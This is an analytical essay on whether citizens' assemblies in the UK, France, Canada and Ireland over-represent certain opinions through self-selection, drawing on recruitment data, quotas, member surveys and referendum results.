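Lord's letter and Coxcoon's study are easy to reconcile. An assembly can have the right share of people who are concerned about the climate and too few Conservatives, because many Conservatives are concerned too. In the British simulation by Kalayci and colleagues, a party quota hardly improved the balance of concern. Because party and concern are only weakly associated, there is no reason to expect a concern quota to produce the right mix of parties either.

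Whether this affects the recommendations depends on what the panel has to decide. A concerned Conservative and a concerned Green might agree that climate change is serious. They are more likely to disagree about a tax on flying or a ban on gas boilers, and climate assemblies spend most of their time on such questions.

### Climate Assembly UK

Climate Assembly UK, the best-known British example, met in 2020 to advise Parliament on reaching net zero emissions. It had more money and a bigger pool than a county assembly, and its organisers published an unusually full account of the selection. Starting on 6 November 2019, they sent 30,000 letters, according to the assembly's website. Four fifths went to addresses drawn at random from the whole country and one fifth to addresses in the most deprived areas, where the organisers expected fewer replies. About 2,000 people responded, an acceptance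 rate of almost 7%, according to press reports collected in Equality by Lot's *Two views on Climate Assembly UK* (2020).

A computer then selected 110 people by age, gender, education, ethnicity, region, urban or rural residence, and attitude to climate change. Party support and past voting were not among the criteria. Politicians, their staff and paid party employees could not apply, but this rule did not balance the parties' supporters.

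The organisers aimed for 105 members who matched the population. They gave the other five places to people from very small groups or groups they thought likely to drop out. They also deliberately over-represented, by a small amount, people with little concern about the climate. The benchmark was a 2019 Ipsos MORI poll.

| Concern about climate change | UK poll | Seats out of 110 at the poll's shares | Members selected |
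|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 51.8% | 57.0 | 54 |
| Fairly concerned | 33.2% | 36.5 | 36 |
| Not very concerned | 9.3% | 10.2 | 16 |
| Not at all concerned | 5.1% | 5.6 | 3 |
| Other | 0.6% | 0.7 | 1 |

By this measure the assembly did not lean towards climate activism. The two unconcerned groups had 19 seats, about three more than their share, and the very concerned had three fewer than theirs. About six of the 110 seats would have to change category for a perfect match. A pure lottery in which nobody refused would typically be off by about as much by chance.

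Even so, people who were "not at all concerned" had only about half the seats that their share of the public would give them, while people who were "not very concerned" had 50% more than theirs. If unconcerned volunteers had split between the two answers as the unconcerned public did, a random 19 of them would include three or fewer "not at all concerned" people a little over 5% of the time. That is borderline evidence on its own, but the jury attracted none of these people, and the most extreme sceptics were also missing from Sweden's climate assembly. People who are not at all concerned seem to be regularly underrepresented among volunteers.

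*Evaluation of CAUK* found that the assembly's members were broadly representative demographically, and that groups who usually take part more in politics, such as older, more educated white men, did not dominate.

Evaluators also tracked members' concern over time. Figures published by Involve, the charity that helped run the assembly, show that 46% of members were "very concerned" at the start, compared with 49% at selection and 52% in the poll. Both differences are small, and the drop from 49% could be due to a few members who skipped the survey or changed their answer. The starting figure gives no sign that members had played down their concern to win a seat, because it would then probably have risen once they were in.

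By the end of the assembly, 57% of members were very concerned. On a scale where lower numbers mean greater concern, the average moved from 1.68 to 1.53, a statistically significant change. The share who were very concerned rose to 72% a year after the assembly and to 74% two years after its report came out. The change during the assembly is fairly good evidence that taking part made members more concerned, although without a comparison group, it could partly reflect a shift in public opinion at the time. The later figures are harder to interpret because two years of news could also have affected members' views, and those who kept answering surveys may have been the ones who had cared most.

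The members started out slightly less worried about the climate than respondents to the 2019 poll, but by 2022 they were far more worried than those respondents had been. Someone who first met them in 2022 might have blamed recruitment for the difference. A quota on concern can balance opinions at the first meeting, but it doesn't limit how members' views change afterwards. Nor should it, since much of the reason for holding an assembly is to let people change their minds in light of evidence.

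The assembly's party balance is much less clear than its balance on climate concern. The evaluators recorded where members placed themselves on a left–right scale. Involve reports that members' positions on this scale had no significant relationship with how many changes they later made in their own behaviour, so the assembly seems to have affected people across the spectrum. But the same result could occur in a group with too few people on the right. A left–right scale is also only a partial substitute for party support, especially when one party's supporters are spread over much of it. Testing for Coxcoon's lean at national level would require comparing the members' positions with those of the public.

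### Adding political views to the quotas

The energy panel that began work in April 2024 was designed to avoid this problem. Forty people met over two years, in 28 evening sessions online and eight full days in Manchester, to consider how Britain could use less energy. In *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies*, Yuille, Broad and colleagues (2026) list political views among the selection criteria, alongside climate concern, age, gender, occupation, ethnicity, disability and urban or rural residence. They write that assemblies have seldom selected on political views, which has led to political imbalance. They cite Coxcoon's study for this, so their statement doesn't independently confirm her finding. One of them, Rebecca Willis, is also named on Coxcoon's thesis.

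Yuille and colleagues call the panel "broadly reflective" of the British public but give no breakdown of members' political views, either at selection or at the end. When the panel started, the Energy Demand Research Centre's *EDRC launches citizens’ panel to probe public opinion on energy demand reduction* (2024) described it as representative on demographic indicators such as age, gender and type of occupation. It is therefore unclear how well the organisers met the political quota, and there are some reasons for doubt.

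All 40 members lived within 90 minutes of central Manchester, which was practical for a panel that met so often but excluded most of Scotland, Northern Ireland and the south of England, whose politics differ from those of the north-west. Seven members had left by the panel's midpoint. The organisers used market-research methods to find replacements who fitted the gaps, instead of holding another lottery. This can keep the panel's totals right on every listed criterion, but people found by a recruiter may differ from those who answer a letter. Party support also shifted considerably between 2024 and 2026, as Reform UK gained ground, so a panel that matched the electorate at its first meeting may not have matched it at its last.

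How the organisers define "political views" also matters. According to Coxcoon and colleagues, Conservatives in rural England occupy something like the middle ground on local climate policy, and their resistance has to do with protecting the countryside and with national identity. Resistance among Reform supporters is more ideological. If a quota put both groups in a single right-wing category, organisers could fill it entirely from one of them.

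Yuille and colleagues describe a vocal minority with deeply held objections who sometimes dominated the conversation. Of the members, 11% firmly opposed heat pumps, and most strongly opposed a tax on meat. These views would be surprising in a panel of environmentalists, so they count slightly in favour of the selection, though a panel chosen without the political quota might have included the same objectors.

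The make-up of this panel matters more than usual because the researchers fed its votes into a model of the British energy system. They capped the number of existing homes that could switch to heat pumps according to the share of members willing to have one. Each of the 40 members accounts for 2.5 percentage points of that share, so a lean of four seats could shift it by as much as 10 points. In the final scenario, energy demand falls by 37% between 2025 and 2050, and 84% of members supported a cut of at least that size. This main conclusion is more robust, because about 14 members would have to change sides before the majority disappeared, far more than any shortage of Conservatives is likely to explain. The 37% figure is less certain. The researchers built it up from votes on individual measures, and a modest lean in the same direction on each could have made the total too high.

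## The French conventions on climate and on the end of life

France's first two large national citizens' assemblies, called conventions, dealt with the climate (2019–20) and the end of life (2022–23). Both had six demographic quotas and no attitude quota. Climate Assembly UK, which overlapped with the first, did have an attitude quota, so the French climate convention gives some idea of what a national climate panel looks like without one. Researchers who surveyed the French climate convention's members on the first day found them greener and far more trusting than other French people, but still judged it broadly representative.

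President Macron announced the climate convention in April 2019, after months of protest by the Yellow Vests, who first opposed fuel taxes and went on to demand more direct democracy. The members had to propose ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". They met for seven three-day sessions and made 149 proposals. About forty researchers observed the work and surveyed the members (Apouey, Fourniau and Tournus, 2020). Their paper, *Raw Data from the Observation of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, makes all the questionnaire results public.

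### From 96,500 phone numbers to 159 members

The organisers recruited by phone because the electoral roll leaves out people who have not registered. Harris Interactive, a polling company, generated 300,000 random numbers under a bailiff's supervision and contacted 96,500 working ones in August and September 2019. Fabre, Apouey and colleagues (2021) report in *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?* that some 11,400 people picked up or answered a text message, of whom 700 were ineligible, 6,600 declined and 4,100 were interested. The company selected 191 of those interested, 16 of whom withdrew at the last minute, and 159 people came to the first session.

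The acceptance rate was either 4% or 36%, depending on who counts as invited. Of the people in contact with the recruiters, 36% were interested, and Apouey, Fourniau and Tournus (2022) cite this figure in *Des citoyennes délibératives et des citoyens délibératifs* as evidence that deliberation appeals to people. But panels that recruit by post count everyone they write to, including those who don't reply. By that standard the rate was 4%, which is ordinary.

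Macron had promised to submit the proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the regulators. Thierry Pech, who co-chaired the committee that ran the convention, and his adviser Clara Pisani-Ferry believe the promise helped recruitment. A common objection among the Belgians Jacquet interviewed was that a panel would have no effect, and the promise would have answered it.

The six quotas covered sex, age, education, occupation, region and type of settlement. Members received a daily allowance, compensation for lost income, and help with travel and childcare. Even so, people with little schooling were especially unlikely to accept an invitation. People without the baccalauréat, the school-leaving certificate, made up 41% of the members at the first session, compared with 50% of the population. People from the Paris region made up 25% of the members and 18% of the population.

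These deviations are too small to explain the larger differences in opinion described below. A nine-point shortage of people without the certificate can shift the share giving an answer by at most nine points, and by that much only if everyone with the certificate gave one answer and everyone without it gave the other.

### The case against an attitude quota

Fabre and colleagues accept that an attitude quota could in principle make a panel more representative. They object on practical grounds that an organiser needs to know how many people in the country hold each view, and no source for that is as reliable as the census is for age or education. Pech and Pisani-Ferry (2020), in *Convention citoyenne pour le climat*, raise the same difficulty about which survey to use. They still recommend that future conventions add an attitude to the selection criteria, although Pech had helped to run a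 convention that had no such criterion.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because a benchmark less accurate than the census is still useful if it is closer to the truth than the volunteers are. Pech and Pisani-Ferry give an example from the survey by Fabre's team. Asked how important it was to them to protect the environment, 45% of the members gave the top mark of 10, compared with 25% of a national sample of 1,003 people. A quota of 25% would have brought the convention closer to the public as long as the true figure was below 35%, halfway between the two. Chance error in a sample of that size is less than three points, so the quota would have been harmful only if the survey was seriously biased.

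Fabre and colleagues also rely on opinion surveys to show that the convention was representative. If such surveys are too unreliable for setting opinion quotas, they can't be much more reliable for showing that a panel chosen without those quotas is balanced.

Choosing which question to base a quota on seems to me the harder problem. 76% of the members expected the consequences of climate change to be extremely painful, compared with 71% of the public. A quota on that answer would have changed almost nothing, and the 20-point gap on the importance of the environment would probably have remained. A quota on the importance of the environment would have corrected that gap. Nobody could have known which question to use before seeing the volunteers' answers to both.

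Pech and Pisani-Ferry also consider making attendance compulsory, as it is for French jurors. This would eliminate self-selection. But they doubt that people who reject the whole process would deliberate well, and they think compulsion would need a firm basis in law.

### What the members thought on the first day

Fabre and colleagues asked members and the public the same questions. Members answered on 4 October 2019, the first day of the first session. The researchers surveyed two samples of the public, each of about 1,000 people, one in April and May 2020 and the other in October and November. Both samples matched the population on the convention's six characteristics. For some questions the researchers also used existing national surveys.

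Members resembled the public in their satisfaction with life and in how often they felt they faced hardships that the authorities and the media overlook. They held similar views on how serious climate change is and on the need to change lifestyles. They ranked specific climate measures in much the same order as the public, but rated them more favourably. They were more likely to want France to take the lead on the climate, and much more likely to see lobbies as an obstacle.

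The climate convention's members differed most from the public on questions that had little to do with the climate. Among members, 87% were confident that randomly chosen citizens can deliberate productively on complex questions, compared with about three in ten of the public. Hoibian, Albérola and Taboury, who evaluated the end-of-life convention for the research centre CRÉDOC in 2023, report that 48% of the climate convention's members thought most people can be trusted, compared with 18% of the public.

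It is possible to work out how strong self-selection would have to be to produce each gap by itself. If m is the share of members who give an answer and p the share of the public, then people who hold that view must have been

$$\frac{m/(1-m)}{p/(1-p)}$$

times as likely to become members as everyone else. This assumes that the survey of the public was accurate and that the first day changed nobody's answers.

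| | Members | Public | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that randomly chosen citizens can deliberate | 87% | about 30% | about 16 |
| Most people can be trusted | 48% | 18% | 4.2 |
| Social and associative action matters (9 or 10 out of 10) | 40% | 19% | 2.8 |
| Protecting the environment matters (10 out of 10) | 45% | 25% | 2.5 |
| In favour of encouraging cleaner or shared vehicles | 87% | 79% | 1.8 |
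| Climate change will have extremely painful consequences | 76% | 71% | 1.3 |

With about 150 members answering, chance could easily explain the last gap and might barely explain the one on vehicles, but it could not plausibly explain the other four.

Self-selection alone probably doesn't explain the ratio of 16, which is nearly twice the ratio for climate concern in Jersey. People who had just agreed to spend several weekends in a citizens' assembly had good reason to hope that such assemblies work, and Fabre and colleagues mention wishful thinking as a possible explanation. Also, most of the 87% were only "rather" confident.

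Apouey and colleagues (2022) note that almost none of the convention's members had taken part in a similar exercise or even been to a public meeting, and that few had regular political experience beyond voting. The membership may therefore have been skewed much more in trust than in political activity, although both are often called engagement.

Fabre and colleagues could not obtain members' voting records or left–right positions, so it is unclear whether there was a French equivalent of the shortage of Conservatives that Coxcoon found on British climate panels.

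### Two weak points in the comparison

Members answered the questions after the convention had begun, when they had already met experts and each other and knew their mandate. This might have nudged them towards greener or more egalitarian answers. Fabre and colleagues tried to address this by including general questions about values, which a day of talks is less likely to change. They leave open whether trusting people were keener to come, a day with the other members made people more trusting, or both.

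The reply on values is good, but it partly undermines their conclusion, because members differed from the public on values too. They placed more weight on imagination and independence in children and less on obedience and hard work. They were also more likely to think that schools should teach people to be alert and critical rather than instil discipline. A morning of climate lectures doesn't explain these differences. It also doesn't explain why members were slightly less in favour of taking from the rich to give to the poor, since a mandate that mentioned social justice should have pushed them the other way. These differences probably come mainly from self-selection, and partly from the shortage of less educated members.

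Twenty-eight members answered the same questions on six climate measures at the first session and again three months later. Approval of a measure rose or fell by nine points on average. The biggest change was on building more densely in cities, where approval rose from 28% to 60%. If three months of work usually shifted opinions by less than ten points, one day is unlikely to have produced the whole 20-point gap on the environment. But 28 people is a small group, and members' trust in each other may well grow faster than their support for a tax.

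The public answered at least six months after the members did, and a pandemic began in between. Approval of the same six measures changed by about four points on average between the two public samples, so the effect of the delay is probably smaller than the gaps in the table.

The other weak point is the benchmark, since both public samples were quota samples and could be skewed too. Fabre and colleagues give two reasons for trusting theirs. The first is that only 16% of people who started the survey dropped out, while 64% of those who engaged with the convention's recruiters, including the 700 who were ineligible, did not continue. The second is that election polls, which use the same method, are fairly accurate on average.

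The 16% is less reassuring than it sounds because it leaves out everyone who never started the survey, the counterparts of the roughly 85,000 unsuccessful phone contacts. Still, correcting an error in the benchmark wouldn't necessarily make the convention's lean smaller. If people who avoid surveys are less trusting than people who answer them, the public's true level of trust is below 18% and the lean was even larger than it appears.

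### Did the lean change the proposals?

Fabre and colleagues define representativity strictly, as a sample reflecting the population's distribution on any variable. By that definition, the convention was unrepresentative on trust and on several values. They call it "broadly representative" by a looser standard, relying especially on the finding that majorities of the public supported all but one of the proposals in their survey.

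That finding is some evidence about whether the lean did harm, but much weaker evidence about whether it existed. Encouraging cleaner vehicles had the support of 87% of members and 79% of the public, so the convention leaned by eight points but the majority was the same. A lean reverses a majority only when opinion is fairly close. The surveys also covered only the measures they asked about, so they can't show what a less green convention would have proposed or left out.

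The exception was a proposal to lower the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h, which a majority of the public opposed. The convention adopted it on the last weekend with 59.7% of the votes, well below its support for the other measures. It would have failed if 10% of voters had switched sides. Several of the first-day gaps were at least that large, so self-selection could have decided this vote. Deliberation may also have contributed, although among the 28 members who answered twice, support for the limit rose only from 52% to 57% between the first session and the fourth.

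Leaning green did not mean supporting every green measure, though. In the same small group, the number strongly opposed to a carbon tax rose from three to eight, while the number strongly in favour rose from one to two.

Of the people who had heard of the convention by late 2020, 49% thought its members were not representative. Two thirds of this group thought it had too many environmentalists or government supporters. The members' environmental values gave the first complaint some basis, but without data on how members voted, nobody can say whether the second was right.

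Fabre and colleagues add that the fair comparison is with the French parliament, which is not representative demographically or politically. This is a reasonable defence of holding a convention at all, but it is a lower standard than matching the public.

### The convention on the end of life

Pech and Pisani-Ferry thought France was not divided enough over the climate for the convention to need special precautions. They worried more about more divisive subjects. The next convention considered whether to allow some form of assisted dying, which was arguably such a subject, but its organisers again set no attitude quota. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an official advisory body, ran it. The convention's 184 members met for 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023.

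Apouey, Pénigaud and Santoro (2025) found in *Citizens' Convention on End-of-Life (France, 2022–2023). Volume 1* that the end-of-life convention matched the population on sex, age and region, but had too many graduates, managers, people in intermediate professions and residents of large urban areas, and too few disadvantaged people. They concluded that it was "not really representative", a harsher verdict than the climate convention received.

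Hoibian and colleagues are less critical of the quotas, but their figures support the more critical view on class. Managers and professionals held 18% of the seats but make up 10% of adults. Intermediate professions held 24%, against 15% of adults, and manual workers held 8%, against 13%. Recruiters had the most trouble recruiting people without qualifications, particularly mothers in low-skilled jobs, while manual workers worried about money and how their employers would react. This time the government had made clear that the convention was only advisory, and one of the main reasons people hesitated when recruiters called was that they doubted it would matter.

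Apouey and colleagues also compare some of the members' questionnaire answers with national surveys. On assisted dying itself, Hoibian and colleagues compare public opinion with the members' votes at the end of the convention. Those votes reflect any lean the members arrived with as well as anything they learned during the convention.

CESE's *Fin de vie* (2026) records that 75.6% supported active assistance in dying in the final vote. In CRÉDOC's national survey, support for such assistance for very old people with an incurable illness was eight points higher, at more than eight in ten. The convention's proposal covered adults of any age with an incurable physical illness or physical suffering that treatment can't relieve, and Hoibian and colleagues suspect that the survey's mention of old age accounts for the difference. If supporters of a new law had been much keener to volunteer than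 opponents, this was no longer visible in the final vote.

The gap was far wider on access without conditions, which 22% of members supported, compared with 56% of the public in 2023. Hoibian and colleagues ask whether recruitment or deliberation was responsible. Recruitment alone could explain the gap only if opponents of unconditional access were four or five times as likely as supporters to become members. By the same reasoning, opponents of the more limited version would have been less than twice as likely as its supporters to become members. It would be odd for recruitment to skew opinion so much more on one question than on the other. Months of hearing from doctors, patients and families seem a better explanation, although the two questions were also worded differently.

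By February 2023, after the deliberation phase, 75% of the members present supported active assistance and 19% opposed it, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Fin de vie*. These shares barely changed before the final vote. However, more than half of the 123 members who answered CRÉDOC's questionnaire said they had changed their minds at some point, and the votes alone don't show when.

The organisers also gave minority views more room than their share of the membership. After some members complained that nobody was listening to them, the governance committee introduced separate groups for people who shared an opinion. According to the final report, the majority gave the minority half of the speaking time and half of the space in the report, and 92% of members then approved the report. These measures protect a minority's arguments even when recruitment has left it with too few seats, but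 they don't make up for the votes it lacks.

Thierry Beaudet, then the president of CESE, told the Assemblée nationale that the draw was meant to reflect the diversity of French society, not to be statistically representative. Pech and Pisani-Ferry had said much the same of the climate convention. By that standard, leaving out a point of view is a more serious fault than over-representing one by a few percentage points. But the proportions still matter, because both conventions counted votes and people quote the percentages.

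Some error in the percentages would matter little on the principle of assisted dying, because the public had backed it by similar margins in surveys since 2014. Parliament gave final approval to a law in July 2026. The convention was more divided over the form assisted dying should take. CESE's *Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie*, the official summary, reports that 39.9% wanted patients to choose freely between assisted suicide and euthanasia, while 28.2% wanted assisted suicide to be the rule and euthanasia an exception. If all 184 members voted, eleven switching from the first option to the second would have closed that gap.

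## Canadian and Irish assemblies whose proposals went to referendum

Members of France's climate convention were unusually trusting, but few had been politically active beyond voting. Lang (2007), in *But is it For Real?*, observed British Columbia's 2004 assembly on electoral reform for 18 months and writes that its members were more likely than other people to take part in church groups or other community activities. The organisers had selected members by age, sex and electoral district, which would not have shown this difference.

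### How British Columbia and Ontario chose their members

British Columbia asked its assembly whether the province should keep first-past-the-post, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins the seat. It planned to seat one man and one woman from each of the 79 districts. According to the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), the electoral office drew names from the voters' list to match each district's age profile. Staff wrote to 23,034 people, and 1,715 replied. They then invited up to ten men and ten women per district, again taking age into account, to a meeting that explained the work. Of the 1,441 invited, 964 came, and 50 of those withdrew at the meeting. Staff put the remaining names in envelopes marked only with sex and district, and drew the members from these.

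Age therefore shaped who got a letter and who got an invitation, but it played no part in the final draw.

| Age | Adults in the province | People who replied | People at the meetings | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 11% | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| 25–39 | 26% | 23% | 26% | 24% |
| 40–55 | 32% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 56–70 | 17% | 23% | 23% | 28% |
| 71 and over | 14% | 7% | 7% | 6% |

About 10% of the people aged 56 to 70 who got a letter replied, compared with 4% of those over 70. About half of the assembly's 11-point surplus of 56-to-70-year-olds came from their reply rate, and the other half came from the last draw. The half from the last draw could easily be luck, since the standard deviation of that draw was a little over three points. According to the official report, the membership "generally reflected" the province, which is a fair description of the younger groups but overstates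 the match for the two oldest.

The organisers set no quota on education or ethnicity. Lang reports that members were somewhat better educated than the public, and that visible minorities made up 11% of the assembly but 22% of the province. The draw selected no one from an aboriginal community, so the chair added two seats and filled them by lot from aboriginal people who had attended the meetings.

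Ontario's assembly of 2006–07 had one member from each of 103 districts, plus a chair, and its organisers used much the same method. French (2012), in *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies*, judges the outcome a credible, though not perfect, demographic match.

### More engaged than their neighbours

The fullest study of the two Canadian assemblies, and of a Dutch one modelled on them, is *When Citizens Decide* (2011) by Patrick Fournier and colleagues. According to French's review, they accept that the assemblies could not perfectly mirror the population, because only about 6% of invited voters responded. They also found that taking part left members better informed and more interested in politics, but did not otherwise make them better citizens. If researchers measure members' political interest only at the end of the process, some of what looks like self-selection will therefore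 be the effect of a year spent studying electoral systems.

Lang's comparison of community activity doesn't have that problem if, as she implies, it refers to what members did before they joined. But her source is a personal communication from Ken Carty, the assembly's chief research officer, and she gives no figures, so the comparison is good evidence for the direction of the lean but doesn't show its size.

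Lang also describes members as people who liked to learn and who finished what they started. She bases this on interviews with about a third of them. People who had volunteered for months of lectures and kept attending would be likely to describe themselves this way, and Lang didn't put the same questions to people who didn't take part. The members' behaviour is better evidence that they finished what they started, since only one of the 161, including the chair, resigned in eleven months.

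The selection meetings may have contributed to both the low drop-out and the lean. A third of the people invited to a meeting didn't attend, and those who did had to confirm in person that they would commit to the work. This is a sensible way to find reliable members, but it also gives people who are busy, shy or only mildly interested another chance to leave before the draw, and their replacements can match them exactly in age and sex.

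Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues later measured this sort of self-selection in an Austrian experiment. *Representative Personalities?* studied nine one-day assemblies held in 2023 on how the country should handle future crises. Participants scored higher than a broader sample of Austrians on locus of control, roughly the belief that one's own efforts determine what happens in life. The researchers had also sent 14,999 people one of three invitation letters at random. The standard letter asked for ideas and solutions, another asked for personal experiences, and the third stressed that different views mattered and that people would be heard. The third letter attracted the most applicants and made the assemblies more representative on this trait. Organisers can therefore reduce some differences that they can't set quotas on by asking less of people in the invitation. This result doesn't show whether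 the extra applicants also held different opinions.

Overrepresenting engaged people on a panel wouldn't obviously favour one answer on electoral reform. Churchgoers and club secretaries have no particular reason to prefer one way of counting votes. People who enjoy learning might be less put off by a complicated system, such as the one British Columbia's assembly chose, but this is a guess.

It would matter more if the members were disproportionately dissatisfied with the existing system. French cites a researcher, Ratner, who sat in on a discussion group on the first day and found members "already sympathetic to a less adversarial model of electoral politics". By then they had heard a lecture from Carty that contrasted adversarial systems, which force a simple choice for or against, with consensual ones that represent more opinions. As with the French climate convention, the first observation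 came a little too late to separate the views people arrived with from the influence of what they had just heard. Lang later noticed that few members could or would make a credible case for first-past-the-post. Recruitment, the teaching or the merits of the question could have caused this.

### The referendum as a test

Without good data on members' starting opinions, people often judge an assembly by how voters respond to its proposal. The Tyee (2024), in a look back 20 years after the British Columbia assembly, mentions an Irish assembly's proposal that won 66.4% of the vote. People reason that if the public endorses a panel's proposal, the panel must have been a fair sample of the public, and opponents apply the same test when a proposal fails.

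| Proposal and year of referendum | Vote in the assembly | Yes vote in the referendum |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, new voting system, 2005 | 146 to 7 (95%) | 57.3% |
| British Columbia, same system, 2009 | the same vote | 39% |
| Ontario, new voting system, 2007 | 94 to 8 (92%) | 37% |
| Ireland, same-sex marriage, 2015 | 79% | 62.1% |
| Ireland, abortion, 2018 | 87%, 57% or 64%, depending on the question | 66.4% |
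| Ireland, definition of the family, 2024 | majority for change | 32.3% |
| Ireland, care, 2024 | majority for change | 26.1% |

Lang reports the result of British Columbia's 2005 referendum, and French reports the results of the province's 2009 referendum and of Ontario's. Both provinces required 60% of the vote and a majority in 60% of the districts, so British Columbia's 2005 proposal failed even though most voters supported it.

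The trouble with the test is that many things happen between the day members first meet and the day the public votes. Let p be the share of the public who would have backed the proposal on that first day. Then

$$\text{assembly's vote} = p + L + D$$

$$\text{referendum result} = p + C + T + W$$

L is the difference between the members and the public at the start, including both lean and chance. D is the change in members' views as they deliberate. C is the change in public opinion up to polling day, T the effect of some people voting and others not, and W the effect of any difference between what the assembly proposed and what the ballot paper asked. Subtracting one line from the other gives

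$$\text{gap} = L + D - C - T - W$$

Comparing an assembly's vote with the referendum result gives one number, the gap between them, but that gap depends on five unknowns. A gap of zero shows only that the unknowns cancel out. For example, if an assembly starts ten points more favourable than the public, none of its members change their minds, and the campaign raises public support by ten points, the assembly's vote will match the referendum result exactly.

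British Columbia shows how badly the test can mislead, because its voters considered the same assembly's proposal twice. The gap between members' and voters' support was 38 points in 2005 and 56 points in 2009. Any lean the members had in January 2004 can't explain the 18-point increase, since the assembly had already finished its work before the first vote. The increase must have come from the voters, the campaigns and the ballot paper, which asked for a yes or no to the new system in 2005 and a choice between the two named systems in 2009.

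Comparing the provinces leads to the same conclusion. Ontario's assembly was about as united as British Columbia's and had been recruited in much the same way, yet its proposal did 20 points worse than British Columbia's first attempt. The provinces' political histories are a simpler and more plausible explanation than a difference in the assemblies' lean. In 1996 British Columbia's Liberals won the most votes but lost the election. In 2001 they won 77 of the 79 seats with 58% of the vote. French thinks memories of these results may have helped the reform in 2005, and notes that Ontario had experienced nothing as dramatic.

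### Why the Canadian assemblies and voters disagreed

Self-selection alone is unlikely to have produced the assembly's near-unanimity. If the 57.3% in 2005 reflected what the public thought at the outset, supporters of the new system would have had to be about 16 times as likely as opponents to become members. The ratio for confidence in deliberation at the French climate convention was similar, and self-selection was unlikely to be the full explanation there either. It is an even less plausible explanation here because most people had no opinion on the proposal that could have affected their decision to join.

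The proposal was the single transferable vote (STV), in which people rank candidates in districts that elect several members. Fournier and colleagues write that members initially "knew basically nothing about electoral systems". Deliberation must have produced most of the 146 to 7 majority for STV, so D was large. The decision to recommend STV was also fairly robust, because 70 of the members who voted Yes would have had to vote No to defeat it, far more than a modest surplus of dissatisfied voters could account for.

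The same can't be said for the choice of STV over its main rival. Ontario's assembly preferred a mixed-member proportional system, which adds seats from party lists to locally elected ones so that each party's total comes closer to its share of the vote. Most members of the public who addressed British Columbia's assembly also wanted a mixed system. Fournier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two assemblies to the objectives their members valued. French asks whether every comparable assembly in British Columbia would have chosen STV, and whether every one in Ontario would have chosen the mixed system. A second assembly in the same province, with new members and the same teachers, would test this better than any referendum. If the two assemblies disagreed, the most likely reason would be the choice of members.

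Voters knew much less than assembly members. According to Lang, polls before the 2005 vote suggested that only a third of the province had heard of the assembly or the referendum. Fournier and colleagues therefore simulated how people would have voted if everyone had been as well informed as the best-informed minority, and found that support for the assemblies' proposals would have been much higher. In principle this is the right comparison, since a deliberating panel is supposed to reflect what the public would think if it had studied the matter.

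French objects that people may have informed themselves because they already disliked the voting system or were curious about the assembly. In that case, giving everyone else the same information wouldn't give them the same opinion. This is the same problem of self-selection, but among voters. The simulation can correct for differences in age or education between informed and uninformed people, but not easily for whatever made some of them pay attention.

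Agreement is no easier to interpret, because some voters were following the assembly's lead. French describes an analysis of the 2005 vote by Cutler and colleagues, which divided supporters into two groups. The larger group, whom they call populists, mainly needed to know that the members were ordinary people who had deliberated fairly. The smaller group wanted to be sure that the members knew what they were doing. Part of the 57.3% Yes vote therefore reflected trust in the assembly, and a Yes vote cast because the voter believed the assembly was representative isn't evidence that it was.

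### Four Irish referendums

Ireland's better record, two wins out of four, is weaker evidence for assemblies than it first appears. The 79% vote in favour of same-sex marriage came from a constitutional convention in which 33 of the 100 members were politicians, rather than from a panel chosen by lot, and the public didn't vote until two years later.

The 2018 abortion referendum comes closest to a match. The Citizens' Assembly that considered the question in 2016 and 2017 had 99 members and a former judge as chair. In separate votes, 87% of members opposed keeping in full the constitutional provision that protected the unborn, 57% preferred to let parliament decide the law, and 64% favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least early in pregnancy. In the referendum, 66.4% of voters chose to replace the provision and let parliament legislate.

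How closely the assembly matched the 66.4% depends on which of the three figures is compared with it. The 64% makes the assembly look almost exactly like the country, the 87% makes it look 21 points too liberal, and the 57% makes it look nine points too conservative. A case can be made for each. The ballot paper concerned the constitution, which favours using the 87% or the 57%. But the government had published its plan for abortion on request up to 12 weeks, so many voters probably had the 64% question in mind.

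Even the closest match is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members*, 95 members were due at the April 2017 meeting. If 95 people drawn purely by lot had voted on a question with 64% support, the standard deviation of the result would have been about five percentage points. The match would therefore be unsurprising even if the panel had leaned several points either way, before allowing for any effects of the assembly or the campaign.

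The 2024 defeats are no clearer as evidence that the assembly leaned to one side, because voters were judging the government's wording rather than the assembly's. In 2021 the Assembly on Gender Equality had recommended that the constitution protect families beyond those based on marriage. It had also recommended replacing a clause about women's duties in the home with an obligation on the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. The government's care amendment left out the wider community and said that the state would "strive" to support care by family members, which is a weaker commitment than taking measures. Its family amendment would have extended protection to "durable relationships", a phrase whose meaning became a main subject of the campaign.

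Bechtold and colleagues say the public rejected the assembly's recommendations because they were out of line with mainstream opinion. That goes too far, at least on care. Some disability campaigners opposed the care amendment because it promised too little, and people who voted No for that reason may well have agreed with the assembly. The referendum result counts them together with people who wanted to keep the old clause.

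Turnout was also only 44%, compared with 64% in the abortion referendum. Low turnout alone is unlikely to explain the result. If the electorate had been evenly divided, a Yes vote of 32.3% in the family referendum would have required about 60% of opponents to vote and only 29% of supporters. But a smaller difference in turnout, some unhappiness with the wording and political change over three years could together account for a large gap, whether or not the members leaned to one side.

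### The data that would settle it

To find out whether an assembly leaned at the start, researchers need to ask its members and a probability sample of the public the same questions at the same time, before members have read or heard anything. Surveying everyone who accepts an invitation, and as many as possible of those who decline, would also show whether a lean arose in the pool of volunteers or when members were drawn from it. Later surveys of the members and the public sample could separate the effects of deliberation from those of the campaign. Sweden's climate assembly and Climate Assembly UK collected at least the initial survey data from members and the public.

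Recruiters for Ireland's abortion assembly had a good opportunity to ask people their views on abortion, because they spoke to them face to face. According to a 2018 statement by the Citizens' Assembly, interviewers from Red C, a polling company, called at every nth house in randomly chosen areas and filled quotas on sex, age and social class. They asked people to confirm that they could vote in a referendum and were not campaigning on any of the topics. The published method includes no question about what people thought of abortion. Asking one, without setting a quota on the answers, would have taken a few minutes and provided a baseline.

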